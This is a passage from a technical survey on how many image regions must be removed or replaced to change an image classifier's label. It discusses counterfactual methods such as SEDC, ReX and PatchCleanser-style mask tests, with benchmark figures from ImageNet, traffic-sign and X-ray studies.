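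On one set of birds, the original method needed 5.5 swaps on average, and the two swapped cells showed the same part in 8.3% of cases. Adding the match term raised the share of matching parts to 22.0%, but it also raised the average to 6.8 swaps, because the search now skips some swaps that would have raised the target's score more. Vandenhende and colleagues reduced the number of swaps by letting the search take cells from several pictures of the target class. The average fell to 3.5 swaps without the match term and 3.8 with it, and with the term the parts matched in 36.0% of cases. Testing only the 10% of pairs that match best cut the time from 10.82 seconds to 1.15 and raised the average only slightly, to 3.9.

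The same comparison on three collections and two networks, all with 7-by-7 grids, gives these averages:

| Pictures | Network | Original swaps | Matched parts, several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | VGG-16 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Birds (iNaturalist) | VGG-16 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Dogs (Stanford) | VGG-16 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Birds (iNaturalist) | ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
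| Dogs (Stanford) | ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The full method needs fewer swaps on birds and slightly more on dogs. ResNet-50 needs fewer swaps than VGG-16 in every case, possibly because Vandenhende and colleagues swap features at different points in the two networks. In ResNet-50, more convolutional layers follow the swap, and these can spread the new evidence to neighbouring cells. The lower averages therefore may not mean that ResNet-50 relies on smaller parts of the picture.

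### Generating new content inside a fixed region

A generative model can create new evidence instead of taking it from another image. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, noticed that earlier generative methods made changes all over the image. In one example, turning a jay into a bulbul altered the bird's head and feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered to the classifier. Their method lets the generator change only a region chosen in advance and leaves every other pixel unchanged.

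Methods that redraw part of an image can choose the region automatically. They calculate how much each pixel contributes to the current label, add up the contributions within small square cells, and keep the highest-ranking cells until they cover a set share of the image. An image generator trained to fill holes then redraws the region in many small steps, and the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. The generator usually starts from a partly noised version of the original content, so some of the old structure survives.

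Sobieski and colleagues tested this on three pairs of ImageNet classes, in both directions. When 10% of the image could change, the label changed to the target in 94.7% of cases for zebras and sorrel horses, and in every case for cheetahs and cougars and for two breeds of cat. At 30%, the rate for zebras and sorrel horses rose to 99.7%. The researchers also steered the generator more strongly at 10%, so this small difference doesn't show the effect of area alone.

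The more revealing test used irregular regions placed without regard to the classifier or the animal. When these covered 10–20% of the picture, the success rates were still 87.6% for the zebra pair, 96.6% for the big cats and 96.9% for the house cats. Changing a region can change the label even if nobody chose the region for its importance to the old label, because the generator can draw evidence for the new one almost anywhere. Sobieski and colleagues argue that fixing the region makes causal conclusions possible. They are right about the new label, because if nothing else in the picture changed, something in the region must be responsible. But this doesn't show that the old label depended on what the region used to contain.

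This method always edits one region, and the user chooses its size. The useful result is the success rate at a given area. That rate can't be compared with a count of removed segments, because the method doesn't search for the smallest region that works. The method also needs the classifier's gradients and a generator that can produce convincing images of the right kind.

*V-CECE*, by Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, uses no gradients and counts changes to whole objects. It compares the objects listed for a picture with those listed for a similar picture that has the target label, then finds the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other with the least total change. An image generator makes these edits one at a time until the label changes. The total is provably the smallest possible for the lists, but the classifier responds to pixels. On street scenes, the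 edits changed the label for only 84.8% to 88.9% of pictures with two convolutional networks. One edit might insert a car or delete a traffic light, so it could cover many segments or just part of one.

### Choosing the pixels and their new values together

In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) use gradient descent to adjust the pixel values themselves, without a fixed fill or a fixed region. They minimise a classification loss, a penalty on which pixels change, and the squared size of the changes. The classification loss is the highest rival score minus the target's score, or zero if the target already leads. Unlike the loss for a learned mask, it no longer affects the pixels once the label has changed.

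The penalty, XA-L0, is a variation on counting the changed pixels. Let x_i be the new value of pixel i and x_i° its original value. The penalty is

Σ W_ij · σ(|x_i − x_i°|) · σ(|x_j − x_j°|),

summed over pairs of different pixels, with

σ(z) = 2 / (1 + e^(−10z)) − 1.

The function σ is a smooth approximation of a yes-or-no test for whether a pixel has changed. Gradient descent can't use a plain yes-or-no count because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. σ is 0 for an unchanged pixel and approaches 1 as the change grows. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 gives 0.46 and a change of 0.5 gives 0.99.

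The weight W_ij depends on the distance d between the two pixels:

W_ij = 1 − e^(−d²/8).

The penalty for changing two pixels is 0.12 if they are adjacent and practically 1 if they are ten pixels apart. This roughly eightfold difference encourages compact patches.

Kuriabov and colleagues use that version for handwritten digits. For photographs, they use a simpler sum, Σ W_i · σ(|x_i − x_i°|), in which W_i is small for pixels on or near a detected edge. This sum favors changes near outlines, but it has no terms for pairs of pixels, so it doesn't directly favor changing adjacent pixels. In both versions, a final step restores pixels that changed by only a few brightness levels out of 255, as long as the classifier still gives the target label.

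With this much freedom, a search can produce almost any label. Kuriabov and colleagues tested which labels their search could produce for 100 test digits when they capped the sum of the penalty and the squared change. For a convolutional network, their summary figures imply that the search reached about 31% of the wrong labels under the tightest of three caps, 82% under the middle one and practically all under the loosest. For a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, it reached only 3% under the loosest cap. But a forest has no gradients, so the search ran on a neural network trained to imitate it, and some of the failures may come from poor imitation.

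They compared the edge version, XA-L0, with SEDC and CEM on 50 flower photographs that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, with the correct label as the target. CEM also optimises pixel values, but without regard to their position in the picture. XA-L0 changed substantially fewer pixels than SEDC and considerably fewer than CEM, though the paper shows the counts only as boxplots. Its total change was about the same size as CEM's and smaller than SEDC's. Its changes also lay closer to edges, as expected, because its penalty favours changes there.

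Measuring edits in pixels puts SEDC at a disadvantage here. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 37 segments has about 1,356 pixels per segment, so SEDC's smallest possible edit, one segment, typically changes more than a thousand pixels. XA-L0 could change a few hundred pixels along the outline of a flower and touch a dozen segments, so counting segments instead might well reverse the ranking.

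## How many removed regions are usually enough?

Blurring one or two segments out of about three dozen is enough to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from a benchmark of 200 photographs, on which Vermeire and colleagues ran SEDC with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. One segment was enough for 73 of the photographs, and the median was probably two. The mean was probably between three and four, because some photographs needed many more. Vermeire and colleagues published percentages and running times for this benchmark but not the number of segments each photograph needed, so these counts are inferences. The counts also apply to only one network, one segmentation method and one way of filling in removed segments.

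Researchers have tested other networks by blanking squares at each of a fixed set of positions. One square covering 8% of the picture can change the labels of 16% to 30% of correctly classified ImageNet images, depending on the network. Two such squares can change the label of nearly every traffic sign, unless the network was trained on masked pictures.

### The 200-photograph benchmark

Vermeire and colleagues benchmarked SEDC against three methods that rank segments by importance. They took ten random pictures from each of 20 ImageNet classes, divided them into segments with quickshift and removed segments by blurring them. For each picture, SEDC found a set of segments whose removal changed the label. For each of the other methods, they removed the same number of top-ranked segments and checked whether that also changed the label. They ran every method ten times per picture because two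 of the rankings depend on random sampling.

Occlusion, the simplest ranking method, removes each segment on its own and measures the effect on the classifier's score. LIME switches off random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, which gives each segment one coefficient. SHAP estimates each segment's average contribution to the score across different combinations of the other segments.

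| Ranking | Label changed, all 200 pictures | Label changed, where SEDC removed more than one segment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 29.10% | 25.67% |
| SHAP | 44.75% | 34.49% |
| Occlusion | 35.50% | 15.75% |

SEDC's own sets changed the label every time, because the search doesn't stop until they do.

### How often one segment is enough

The paper doesn't say how many pictures the right-hand column covers, but the percentages are precise enough to narrow it down. Occlusion gives the same ranking on every run, so its 15.75% must be a whole number of pictures divided by the total. With a total of no more than 200, only 20 out of 127 and 23 out of 146 round to 15.75%.

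The rates for the other two rankings show which figure is right. With ten runs per picture, each rate must come from a whole number of label changes out of either 1,270 or 1,460 runs. Out of 1,270 runs, 326 label changes give LIME's 25.67% and 438 give SHAP's 34.49%. No whole number out of 1,460 gives either rate. If the published percentages contain no errors, SEDC therefore removed more than one segment in 127 pictures and exactly one in the other 73.

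Removing one segment was enough to change the label for 73 of the 200 pictures, or 36.5%. SEDC tests every segment on its own before it tries any pair, so the minimum for the other 127 is at least two. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move the 36.5% figure by about seven percentage points in either direction, and pictures from other classes might differ by more.

### Why the top-ranked segments often fail

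One segment was enough to change the label in 73 of the 200 pictures. Among these 73, removing the top-ranked segment changed the label in 51 pictures (70%) for occlusion, 63% of runs for SHAP and 35% of runs for LIME. These figures come from subtracting the results for the other 127 pictures from those for all 200.

Occlusion failed on 22 pictures even though, in each one, it had tested a segment whose removal alone changes the label. This happened because occlusion ranks segments by how far removing them lowers the class score, and the largest drop doesn't always put another class ahead, as the invented chihuahua scores at the start showed.

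When changing the label requires removing more than one segment, occlusion's success rate falls from 70% to 16%. The effects of segments on each other also matter here. All three methods give each segment a single number, and removing the top few works well only if their effects roughly add up, which they often don't. Suppose either of a dog's eyes is enough for the network to recognise the breed. Covering one eye barely lowers the score, so both eyes rank low, even though covering both might change the label. The opposite happens with A and B in the invented four-segment picture. Occlusion ranks them highest, but their effects overlap, so removing both leaves the label unchanged.

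SHAP does best on the larger sets, perhaps because it measures each segment in many combinations and so picks up some of these effects, though only as an average. Random sampling also makes SHAP and LIME unstable. On average, only 61% of the segments that LIME selected for a picture over ten runs appeared in every run, compared with 53% for SHAP. But sampling can't be the main problem, because occlusion isn't random and had the lowest success rate on the larger sets.

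The comparison favours SEDC in one respect, because SEDC checks the label after every removal and sets the number of segments that the other methods may use. A ranking that fails with three segments might succeed with four, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many more it would need. The low percentages therefore show that importance rankings are a poor way to find small sets of segments that change the label, but not that the top-ranked segments are unimportant.

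### How large the other sets are

The running times give a rough estimate of the sizes of the 127 larger sets. Occlusion does the same work as SEDC's first round, and each later round takes nearly as much work. If every classifier call takes the same time and SEDC never goes back to an earlier set, dividing SEDC's running time by occlusion's gives roughly the number of rounds, and therefore the number of segments removed.

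| | SEDC | Occlusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.62 s | 1.83 s | 1.98 |
| Mean | 6.57 s | 1.85 s | 3.55 |

The median ratio corresponds to a set of two segments. This agrees with the count of 73, since one-segment pictures make up less than half of the total. For a picture with 37 segments, the mean ratio corresponds to 131 calls, between the 108 needed for a set of three and the 142 needed for a set of four.

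The 200 searches took about 1,314 seconds in total. If the faster half consisted of the 73 one-segment pictures and 27 two-segment pictures, that half took about 230 seconds. That leaves nearly 11 seconds for each picture in the slower half, enough for almost six rounds.

These larger numbers probably overestimate the size of the smallest flipping sets. Returning to an earlier set adds running time without enlarging the final set, and some of the sets probably contain segments that aren't needed to change the label. A fixed start-up time in both programs would instead lower the estimates by making the ratio too small, but the paper gives no sign of a large start-up time.

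The 2020 preprint by Vermeire and colleagues states set sizes only for the chihuahua and for the two cat pictures whose sets were too large to check. Most of the other cats must have needed far fewer segments than those two, because the mean search time for cats was 2.79 seconds on the same model of laptop. That is enough for about one and a half rounds of search if these pictures had as many segments as the ImageNet ones. The LIME and SHAP rankings also did better on cats. LIME's segments changed the label in 48.70% of cases and SHAP's in 61.90%, as we would expect if more of the sets had a single segment.

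Two average segments out of 37 cover about 5% of the picture, but the ones that matter may be larger or smaller than average.

### Blanking one square at every position

When SEDC returns three or more segments, a smaller set may still exist. Research on adversarial patches provides more complete tests, although its purpose is security. An adversarial patch is a sticker whose pattern makes a network mislabel the picture that contains it. A defender can blank out the sticker but doesn't know where it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore uses a set of square masks arranged so that at least one completely covers the sticker wherever it lies.

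Applying the same masks to a picture without a sticker shows whether blanking any one of these squares changes the label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, using 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. Each mask has to be larger than the sticker, because at least one mask must hide the whole sticker wherever it is placed. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide can start at any of 193 positions from left to right. With six masks across, each must hide the sticker at up to 33 of those positions, so it must be 64 pixels wide. A mask that size covers 8.2% of the picture's area. For a sticker 16 pixels wide, the mask must be 50 pixels wide and covers 5.0% of the area.

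Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small patches and relate every patch to all the others. One of the transformers, called MAE, was first trained to reconstruct pictures with most of their patches hidden. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of correctly classified pictures that are misclassified under at least one of the 36 masks.

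| Network | Correct with nothing removed | Lose label to one 5% square | Lose label to one 8% square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 24% | 30% |
| ViT | 81.7% | 16% | 21% |
| MAE | 82.5% | 13% | 16% |

The three networks are about equally accurate on whole images, but ResNet-50's label changes almost twice as often as MAE's. This doesn't show that transformers in general need more regions removed, because these networks also differ in size and earlier training. Increasing the square's area by almost two-thirds raises the share of changed labels by only three to six percentage points.

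These figures are lower than the 36.5% of pictures in which a single quickshift segment was enough, even though the squares are larger than an average segment. One reason may be that a segment can follow the outline of a nose or a wheel, while a square at a fixed position may cover only half of it. MobileNetV2's labels may also be easier to change, and a blur may have an effect that a blank square doesn't.

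Wrong labels probably also account for part of the difference. Vermeire and colleagues chose their pictures at random, so their sample presumably included some that the network had mislabelled, while the table above counts only correct labels. Zhou and colleagues also report MAE results for mislabelled pictures. At least one of the larger masks changed 62% of the wrong labels, compared with 16% of the correct ones. When a network gets a picture wrong, its top class may score only slightly higher than the next, so covering almost anything can change the label.

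Zhou and colleagues also looked at pictures where a single mask produces a confident wrong answer, and found two main kinds. In some, the mask hides the detail that defines the class. A combination lock with its dial covered is classified as "padlock" (score 0.95), which is arguably the right label for what remains visible. Others contain two objects. A picture of a flagpole beside a church is classified as "church" (score 0.96) when the mask covers the flag. The Pomeranian that was classified as "tennis ball" when Zeiler and Fergus covered its face belongs to the second kind.

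### Blanking every pair of squares

PatchCleanser also tests pairs of squares, using two rounds of masking to find the correct label of a picture that may contain a sticker. In the first round, it applies each mask separately and records the network's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. It returns the minority label only if none of these second masks changes it. If no minority label passes, it returns the most common label from the first round.

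Suppose the network labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a sticker that one mask, M, covers. With M in place, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the network gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. If another mask gave a wrong label in the first round, adding M hides the sticker and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the second round. If the correct label was in the minority, it passes the second round because it stays the same when any second mask is added to M. If the correct label was the most common, every minority label fails and PatchCleanser returns the correct label by default. The result is correct in both cases, whatever the sticker looks like.

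This proof about attacks relies on a test that can be run on an ordinary picture, without an attack. The tester blanks out each square alone and each pair of squares, and checks that the network gives the correct label every time. With 36 squares there are 630 pairs, so the test takes 666 calls to the network. If a picture passes, removing any one or two of those 36 squares doesn't change its label.

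On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, and 62.1% passed the test with masks designed for a sticker covering 2% of the picture. So blanking one or two squares can change the label of about 26% of the pictures that it labelled correctly. This figure is approximate because 83.9% is the accuracy with the defence running, and the network's own accuracy may differ slightly. The published rate also doesn't separate the pictures that fail with one square from those that need two.

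*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the test to networks that decide separately whether each kind of object is in a picture. It measures average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms. On the MS-COCO collection of everyday scenes, average precision was 85.3% for clean pictures, but PatchDEMUX could guarantee only 44.9% against a sticker. On PASCAL VOC, the figures were 92.6% and 56.0%. These scores suggest that blanked squares cause many errors even when objects don't compete for a single label. They aren't shares of pictures, though, so we can't use them to work out how many pictures have a small flipping set.

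### Traffic signs

The labels of traffic signs are much easier to change than those of photographs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the two-mask test on a German collection of signs in 43 classes. They used a small five-layer convolutional network on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and a ResNet-50 on pictures of 128 by 128. The masks were 9 pixels wide for the small network and 38 for the ResNet-50, covering about 8% and 9% of the picture. Both networks labelled nearly all the unmasked signs correctly, but only 1.7% of the signs passed all 666 checks with the small network and 4.8% with the ResNet-50.

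Masking the centre of the sign causes most of the errors. When Saxena and colleagues tested the small network with one mask at a time, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, and each of the four central masks gave between 50% and 59%. The network mislabels only 2.1% of complete signs, so the worst central mask must by itself change the label from correct to wrong for at least 57% of signs. Removing that one region is therefore enough for more than half of the signs. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the sample passed the full test. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 differ only in their digits, which a central mask can hide.

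The test is also demanding because a sign fails if just one of its 666 masked versions gets a wrong label. Each central mask appears in 36 of those versions, once alone and 35 times with another mask. A sign that is still labelled correctly with its centre masked may fail when a second mask covers part of what remains.

Zhou and colleagues tested single masks on the same collection of signs, using images of 224 by 224 pixels and separately trained networks. For 56% of the signs that their ResNet-50 labelled correctly, at least one square mask covering about 5% of the picture changed the label. The figure was 40% for ViT and 16% for MAE. So the weakness isn't limited to the networks that Saxena and colleagues trained, although it varies considerably between networks.

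### Training on masked pictures

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks again on pictures with two of the 36 masks applied. They chose the masks at random for each picture, but half the time they took one of the two from the 16 masks nearest the centre. The networks never saw a complete sign during this training. The test stayed the same.

| Network | Training | Correct with nothing removed | Correct under every pair |
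|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | normal | 97.9% | 1.7% |
| Small network | masked | 97.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | masked | 97.9% | 60.0% |

Training on masked signs lowered the networks' accuracy on complete signs by about one percentage point and raised the pass rate by more than 50 points. The signs, the masks and the design of each network were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the training. The number of regions that must be removed therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the picture. Under normal training, at least 95% of these signs had a flipping set of one or two squares. After masked training, about 45% of the signs that the small network labelled correctly still had such a set, as did about 39% of those that the ResNet-50 labelled correctly.

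The normally trained networks may have failed partly because their training images contained no blank squares. But a blank square at the border hardly affected the small network, so the blank area alone can't explain the errors at the centre. The improvement also means that more than half of the signs can still be identified whichever two squares are blanked out. Normal training reinforces a network's use of the symbol in the middle and does little to make it learn anything else.

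Saxena and colleagues tested only 2,000 of the 12,630 available signs and trained each version of each network only once, but neither limitation is likely to explain a difference of 50 points. A more serious limitation is that they used the same 36 masks for training and testing, so the networks may do worse on regions with other shapes or positions.

The estimate that 26% of correct ImageNet labels depend on one or two squares probably comes from networks already trained on images with missing regions. According to Saxena and colleagues, PatchCleanser's networks had extra training with Cutout, which blanks random squares in the training pictures. The share is likely to be higher for a network without such training. For Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50, removing one square was enough to change 30% of the correct labels.

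## Why can a tiny region preserve a label whose loss does not change it?

In one photograph of a school bus, a small patch is enough for a convolutional network to recognise the bus with high confidence. The confidence is also high when only that patch is removed. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of several years' research at Oregon State University, uses this example to suggest that a network can have more than one way to reach the same label. The patch is a sufficient set, but the rest of the bus contains another, which stays intact when the patch is removed.

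### A removal has to damage every sufficient set

Suppose a picture has three segments, A, B and C, and a monotone classifier keeps the label whenever C is visible or A and B are both visible. C alone preserves the label, but removing only C doesn't change it, because A and B are still visible. Removing A, B or both doesn't change it either, because C is still visible. Removing C and one of the others does change it, because the one remaining segment, A or B, can't preserve the label alone. The smallest sets whose removal changes the label are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}.

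Both of them take one segment from {A, B} and the only segment from {C}. Mathematicians call a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection a hitting set of that collection. For a monotone classifier, the flipping sets are exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and the proof is short:

- A removal that misses some sufficient set leaves it fully visible, so a monotone classifier keeps the label.
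- Suppose a removal takes something from every sufficient set. If the label survived, the segments still visible would themselves form a sufficient set, and the removal would have missed that one. So the label changes.

The relation also works in reverse for irreducible sets. The only sets that contain at least one segment from each of {A, C} and {B, C}, and no unnecessary segments, are {C} and {A, B}, the two sufficient sets we started with.

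If a picture has k sufficient sets and no two of them share a segment, each removed segment can damage only one of them, so changing the label takes at least k removals. Overlap can bring the number down. The invented chihuahua at the start had two sufficient sets, {face, ears} and {face, body}, but both included the face, so removing the face was enough. But k is only a minimum. If any two of A, B and C preserve the label, no two of the sufficient pairs are separate, yet removing one segment always leaves a sufficient pair, so it still takes two removals. (Vertex cover, the puzzle behind the hardness proof for neural networks, is the task of finding a small hitting set when every set in the collection has two members.)

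### The relation comes from fault diagnosis

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the relation for machine-learning models in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. In their terms, a sufficient set explains why the model made this prediction, and a flipping set explains why it didn't make another.

Their proof treats each input value as a statement and adds the false statement that the model predicts something other than c, which contradicts the input statements. A sufficient set is an irreducible group of input statements that still contradicts the false one, and a flipping set is an irreducible group whose removal ends the contradiction. Removing statements ends the contradiction only if it removes at least one from every contradictory group, which is the hitting-set relation again. Reiter had already proved this in the 1980s for model-based diagnosis,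 which identifies the parts of a device that could be faulty by comparing its behaviour with its design. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) restates the relation and also credits it to Reiter.

The relation is a useful check, and it exposes an omission in one of Ignatiev and colleagues' own examples. A small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for any long item, and "reads" for a short item that either starts a new thread or has a known author. For an item that is short, new and by a known author, they give "short" and "new" as the only sufficient set. By the tree's rules, "short" and "known author" are also sufficient. The omission is easy to find from the flipping sets. The prediction changes if the item becomes long, or if it becomes a follow-up from an unknown author. A sufficient set must include something from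 each flipping set, so it combines the length with either the thread or the author. The length plays the same role as the face in the chihuahua picture.

The theorem holds for every classifier, monotone or not, because Ignatiev and colleagues use a stricter definition of "sufficient". Fixing the inputs in their sufficient set guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, so fixing more inputs can't break the guarantee. With photographs, "sufficient" usually means only that the label stays the same when a particular fill covers everything outside the set. The label may still change when some of the covered regions are restored.

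### Why the relation fails for image classifiers

For example, a small patch of the ladybug photograph from Kelly and Chockler is enough for the classifier to label it "ladybug", but showing a few more of the original pixels changes the label to "eft" (10 pixels according to the caption, 20 according to the main text).

Removing everything except the patch and those extra pixels changes the label, so the removed pixels form a flipping set, even though none of them are in the sufficient patch. The hitting-set relation is therefore false for this network. But this flipping set is almost the entire photograph, so it doesn't affect the smallest count.

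Evidence for a second class can lower the smallest number of removals that changes the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead of "pomeranian" over "tennis ball" is the sum of +2 for the dog's face, +2 for its body and −3 for a ball, which gives +1 for the whole picture. The face alone and the body alone each give a lead of +2, so they are two separate sufficient sets, and a monotone classifier would need two removals. Here, removing only the face changes the label to "tennis ball", because the lead falls to 2 − 3 = −1. The label changed in the same way when Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face in a photo of a Pomeranian.

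For such a classifier, only the second half of the proof holds. Removing at least one region from every sufficient set always changes the label, because that step doesn't rely on monotonicity, but removing fewer regions may change it too. Finding k separate sufficient sets in a real photograph therefore doesn't prove that at least k regions must be removed to change the label, though it is better evidence for this when the picture contains little that supports another label.

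Kelly and Chockler recover half of the relation by defining a stricter kind of sufficient set, one that keeps the label no matter which other parts of the picture are visible. They prove that, for any classifier, every such set shares pixels with every flipping set. Such a set is hard to check because, with 37 segments, a set of two would have to keep the label in all 2^35 (about 34 billion) partly filled pictures. Their program approximates this check by following a single ranking of the pixels.

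### How small sufficient sets are

ReX ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the label. To find a sufficient set, it adds pixels to a blank picture in that order until the original label returns. To find a complete set, it keeps adding pixels until removing the same pixels from the photograph also changes the label.

The user can require the visible pixels to reach some share of the original score. A last stage can add what Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels until the score matches the original to four decimal places. In their wash basin picture, the complete set scored 0.757, above the whole photograph's 0.6. The last stage therefore had to lower the score, which reached 0.6 only when 82% of the picture was visible. Oddly, the classifier labels the adjustment pixels "wash basin" when they are shown alone.

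Across three image datasets and three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and a transformer called Swin), the sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image. Matching the original score took about 53%. ReX can blank roughly 96% of a typical image and keep the label, while SEDC can usually change the label by blurring about 5%. The networks and fills differ, but the two results are compatible because ReX leaves one sufficient set intact, while SEDC damages enough of them to change the label.

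Neither ReX percentage is the size of a smallest flipping set. The 4% set only has to preserve the label on its own, and removing it from the full photograph may leave other sufficient sets untouched, as in the school bus picture. The 53% set is much larger than a flipping set needs to be, because it has to preserve the label when kept alone and change it when removed, and it includes pixels needed only to correct the score. The published pseudo-code for the last stage also checks only the score, so if the classifier isn't monotone, removing the enlarged set may no longer change the label.

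The 4% figure is probably too high an estimate of the smallest sufficient set, because the result depends on the order in which the program adds the pixels. The average rose to 14% when LIME's ranking replaced ReX's. With the ranking from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network, it was 5% for ResNet50 and 61% for Swin. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, found a similar dependence on the ranking with ResNet50 on six other collections. They set a threshold on each ranking so that the pixels above it would preserve the label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and the area above the threshold differed considerably between rankings.

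### Fifteen networks on the same pictures

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* applies ReX to 15 networks, three from each of five families. ViT and EVA are transformers, and the other three families are convolutional. For each family, the table gives the lowest and highest average size of a sufficient set, as a share of the picture. The last two columns use 500 ImageNet pictures with known labels.

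| Family | Overall | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% |

A ConvNeXt-V2 has the smallest average, 5%, and Inception-ResNet V2 has the largest, 25%. Both are convolutional, so the gap between them isn't due to using a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

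All 15 networks had larger sufficient sets for the pictures they got wrong. After adjustment for differences between the networks, the area was 2.6 percentage points larger for wrong labels. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that one blank square changes wrong labels far more often than correct ones. When the evidence for a label is weak, a network needs more of the picture to produce the label and loses it more easily.

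The paper suggests that the small sets of the largest networks may be a sign of overfitting, and calls such networks "myopic". That is possible, but these networks are also among the most accurate in the comparison. The paper also suggests that the size of the set may instead reflect how well a network can classify a mostly blank picture. An Inception network may need a quarter of the photograph because the blank area interferes with its classification, even if it normally relies on less.

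A label can be hard to remove even if it has a small sufficient set. A picture can contain 20 non-overlapping sets that each cover 5% of it, but only four that each cover 25%. Changing the label could therefore take more removals for a network with small sets than for one with large sets. The comparison can't show whether this happens, because it uses only the top-ranked set in each picture.

It does show that different networks often use different parts of the same photograph. The average overlap between the best networks of two families ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 (no pixel in common) to 1 (identical sets). Some of the low overlap is due to size, because a set covering 5% of the picture can't score much above 0.36 against one covering 23%, even if it lies entirely inside it. But in a picture of a seashell, ResNet-152's set was in a completely different place from the other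 networks' sets, which lay near the top of the shell. A photograph can evidently contain several regions that are each enough for some network, but these results don't show how often several regions are each enough for the same network.

### Counting the sufficient sets in one picture

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted the regions that were each enough to preserve an image's label. They tested VGG, a convolutional network, on ImageNet's validation images. In one image of a goldfinch, three different regions each produced a confident "goldfinch" label. They divided every image into 49 squares and looked for sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original score and contained no smaller set that did. Their beam search starts from a few promising squares, adds one square at a time, and after each round keeps only the best-scoring sets, up to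 15 in the widest version.

For 80% of the pictures, the search found a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, about 20% of the area. That is far more than ReX's 4%, but ReX isn't limited to whole squares and had to preserve only the label, not 90% of the score. The widest search found these numbers of sets per picture:

| Sufficient sets found | Share of pictures, no shared squares | Share of pictures, sets may share one square |
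|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

So about 18% of the pictures had at least two separate sufficient sets, and at least 31% had more than one if sets could share a square. The paper's summary reports an average of about two separate sets per picture, but the percentages imply about 1.2. Another of its tables gives two as the most common number, which can't be right if 79% of pictures have exactly one. The later review from the same university says about 30% of pictures have more than one set when sets can share a square, which agrees with the percentages.

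The true share with separate sets may well be higher than 18%, because beam search can miss some. When it kept only three sets per round, it found two or more separate sets in 13% of the pictures. The 90% threshold could make the count too low or too high. It excludes sets that keep the label with a lower score, but it can also admit sets that lose the label, because another class might score higher still. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* makes this objection and applies it to a 2024 comparison of transformers and convolutional networks by Jiang, Khorram and Li, who used the same kind of search. The objection matters only for less confident labels, because if the original score is above 0.56, 90% of it is more than half the total and no other class can score higher.

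Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people can predict the effect of a removal. Sixty students saw pairs of partly covered pictures and chose the one that would score higher for the original class. Those who had seen a single heat map of the important regions averaged 5.3 or 5.4 correct answers out of ten, depending on the kind of map, barely better than guessing. Another group averaged 8.6 after seeing a structured attention graph, a diagram of up to three different sufficient sets and the effect of removing squares from each. A map of one important region seems to give people little help in predicting what happens when part of the picture is missing.

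### Overdetermined X-rays

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it, as when two rocks break a window at the same moment. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, looked for overdetermination in chest X-rays that a network had classified as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A generative model produces a healthy version of each X-ray, and their method, CLEAR Image, then replaces segments of the original with the matching healthy segments.

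In one X-ray with a score of 1 for effusion, replacing segment 4 alone or segment 11 alone did not change the score. Replacing both lowered it to 0.43 and changed the label to "healthy". Replacing segments 3 and 11 also changed the label. These two flipping sets follow the same pattern as {A, C} and {B, C} in the invented picture. If there are no other irreducible flipping sets and the network behaves monotonically here, segment 11 must be sufficient by itself to preserve the label, and so must segments 3 and 4 together.

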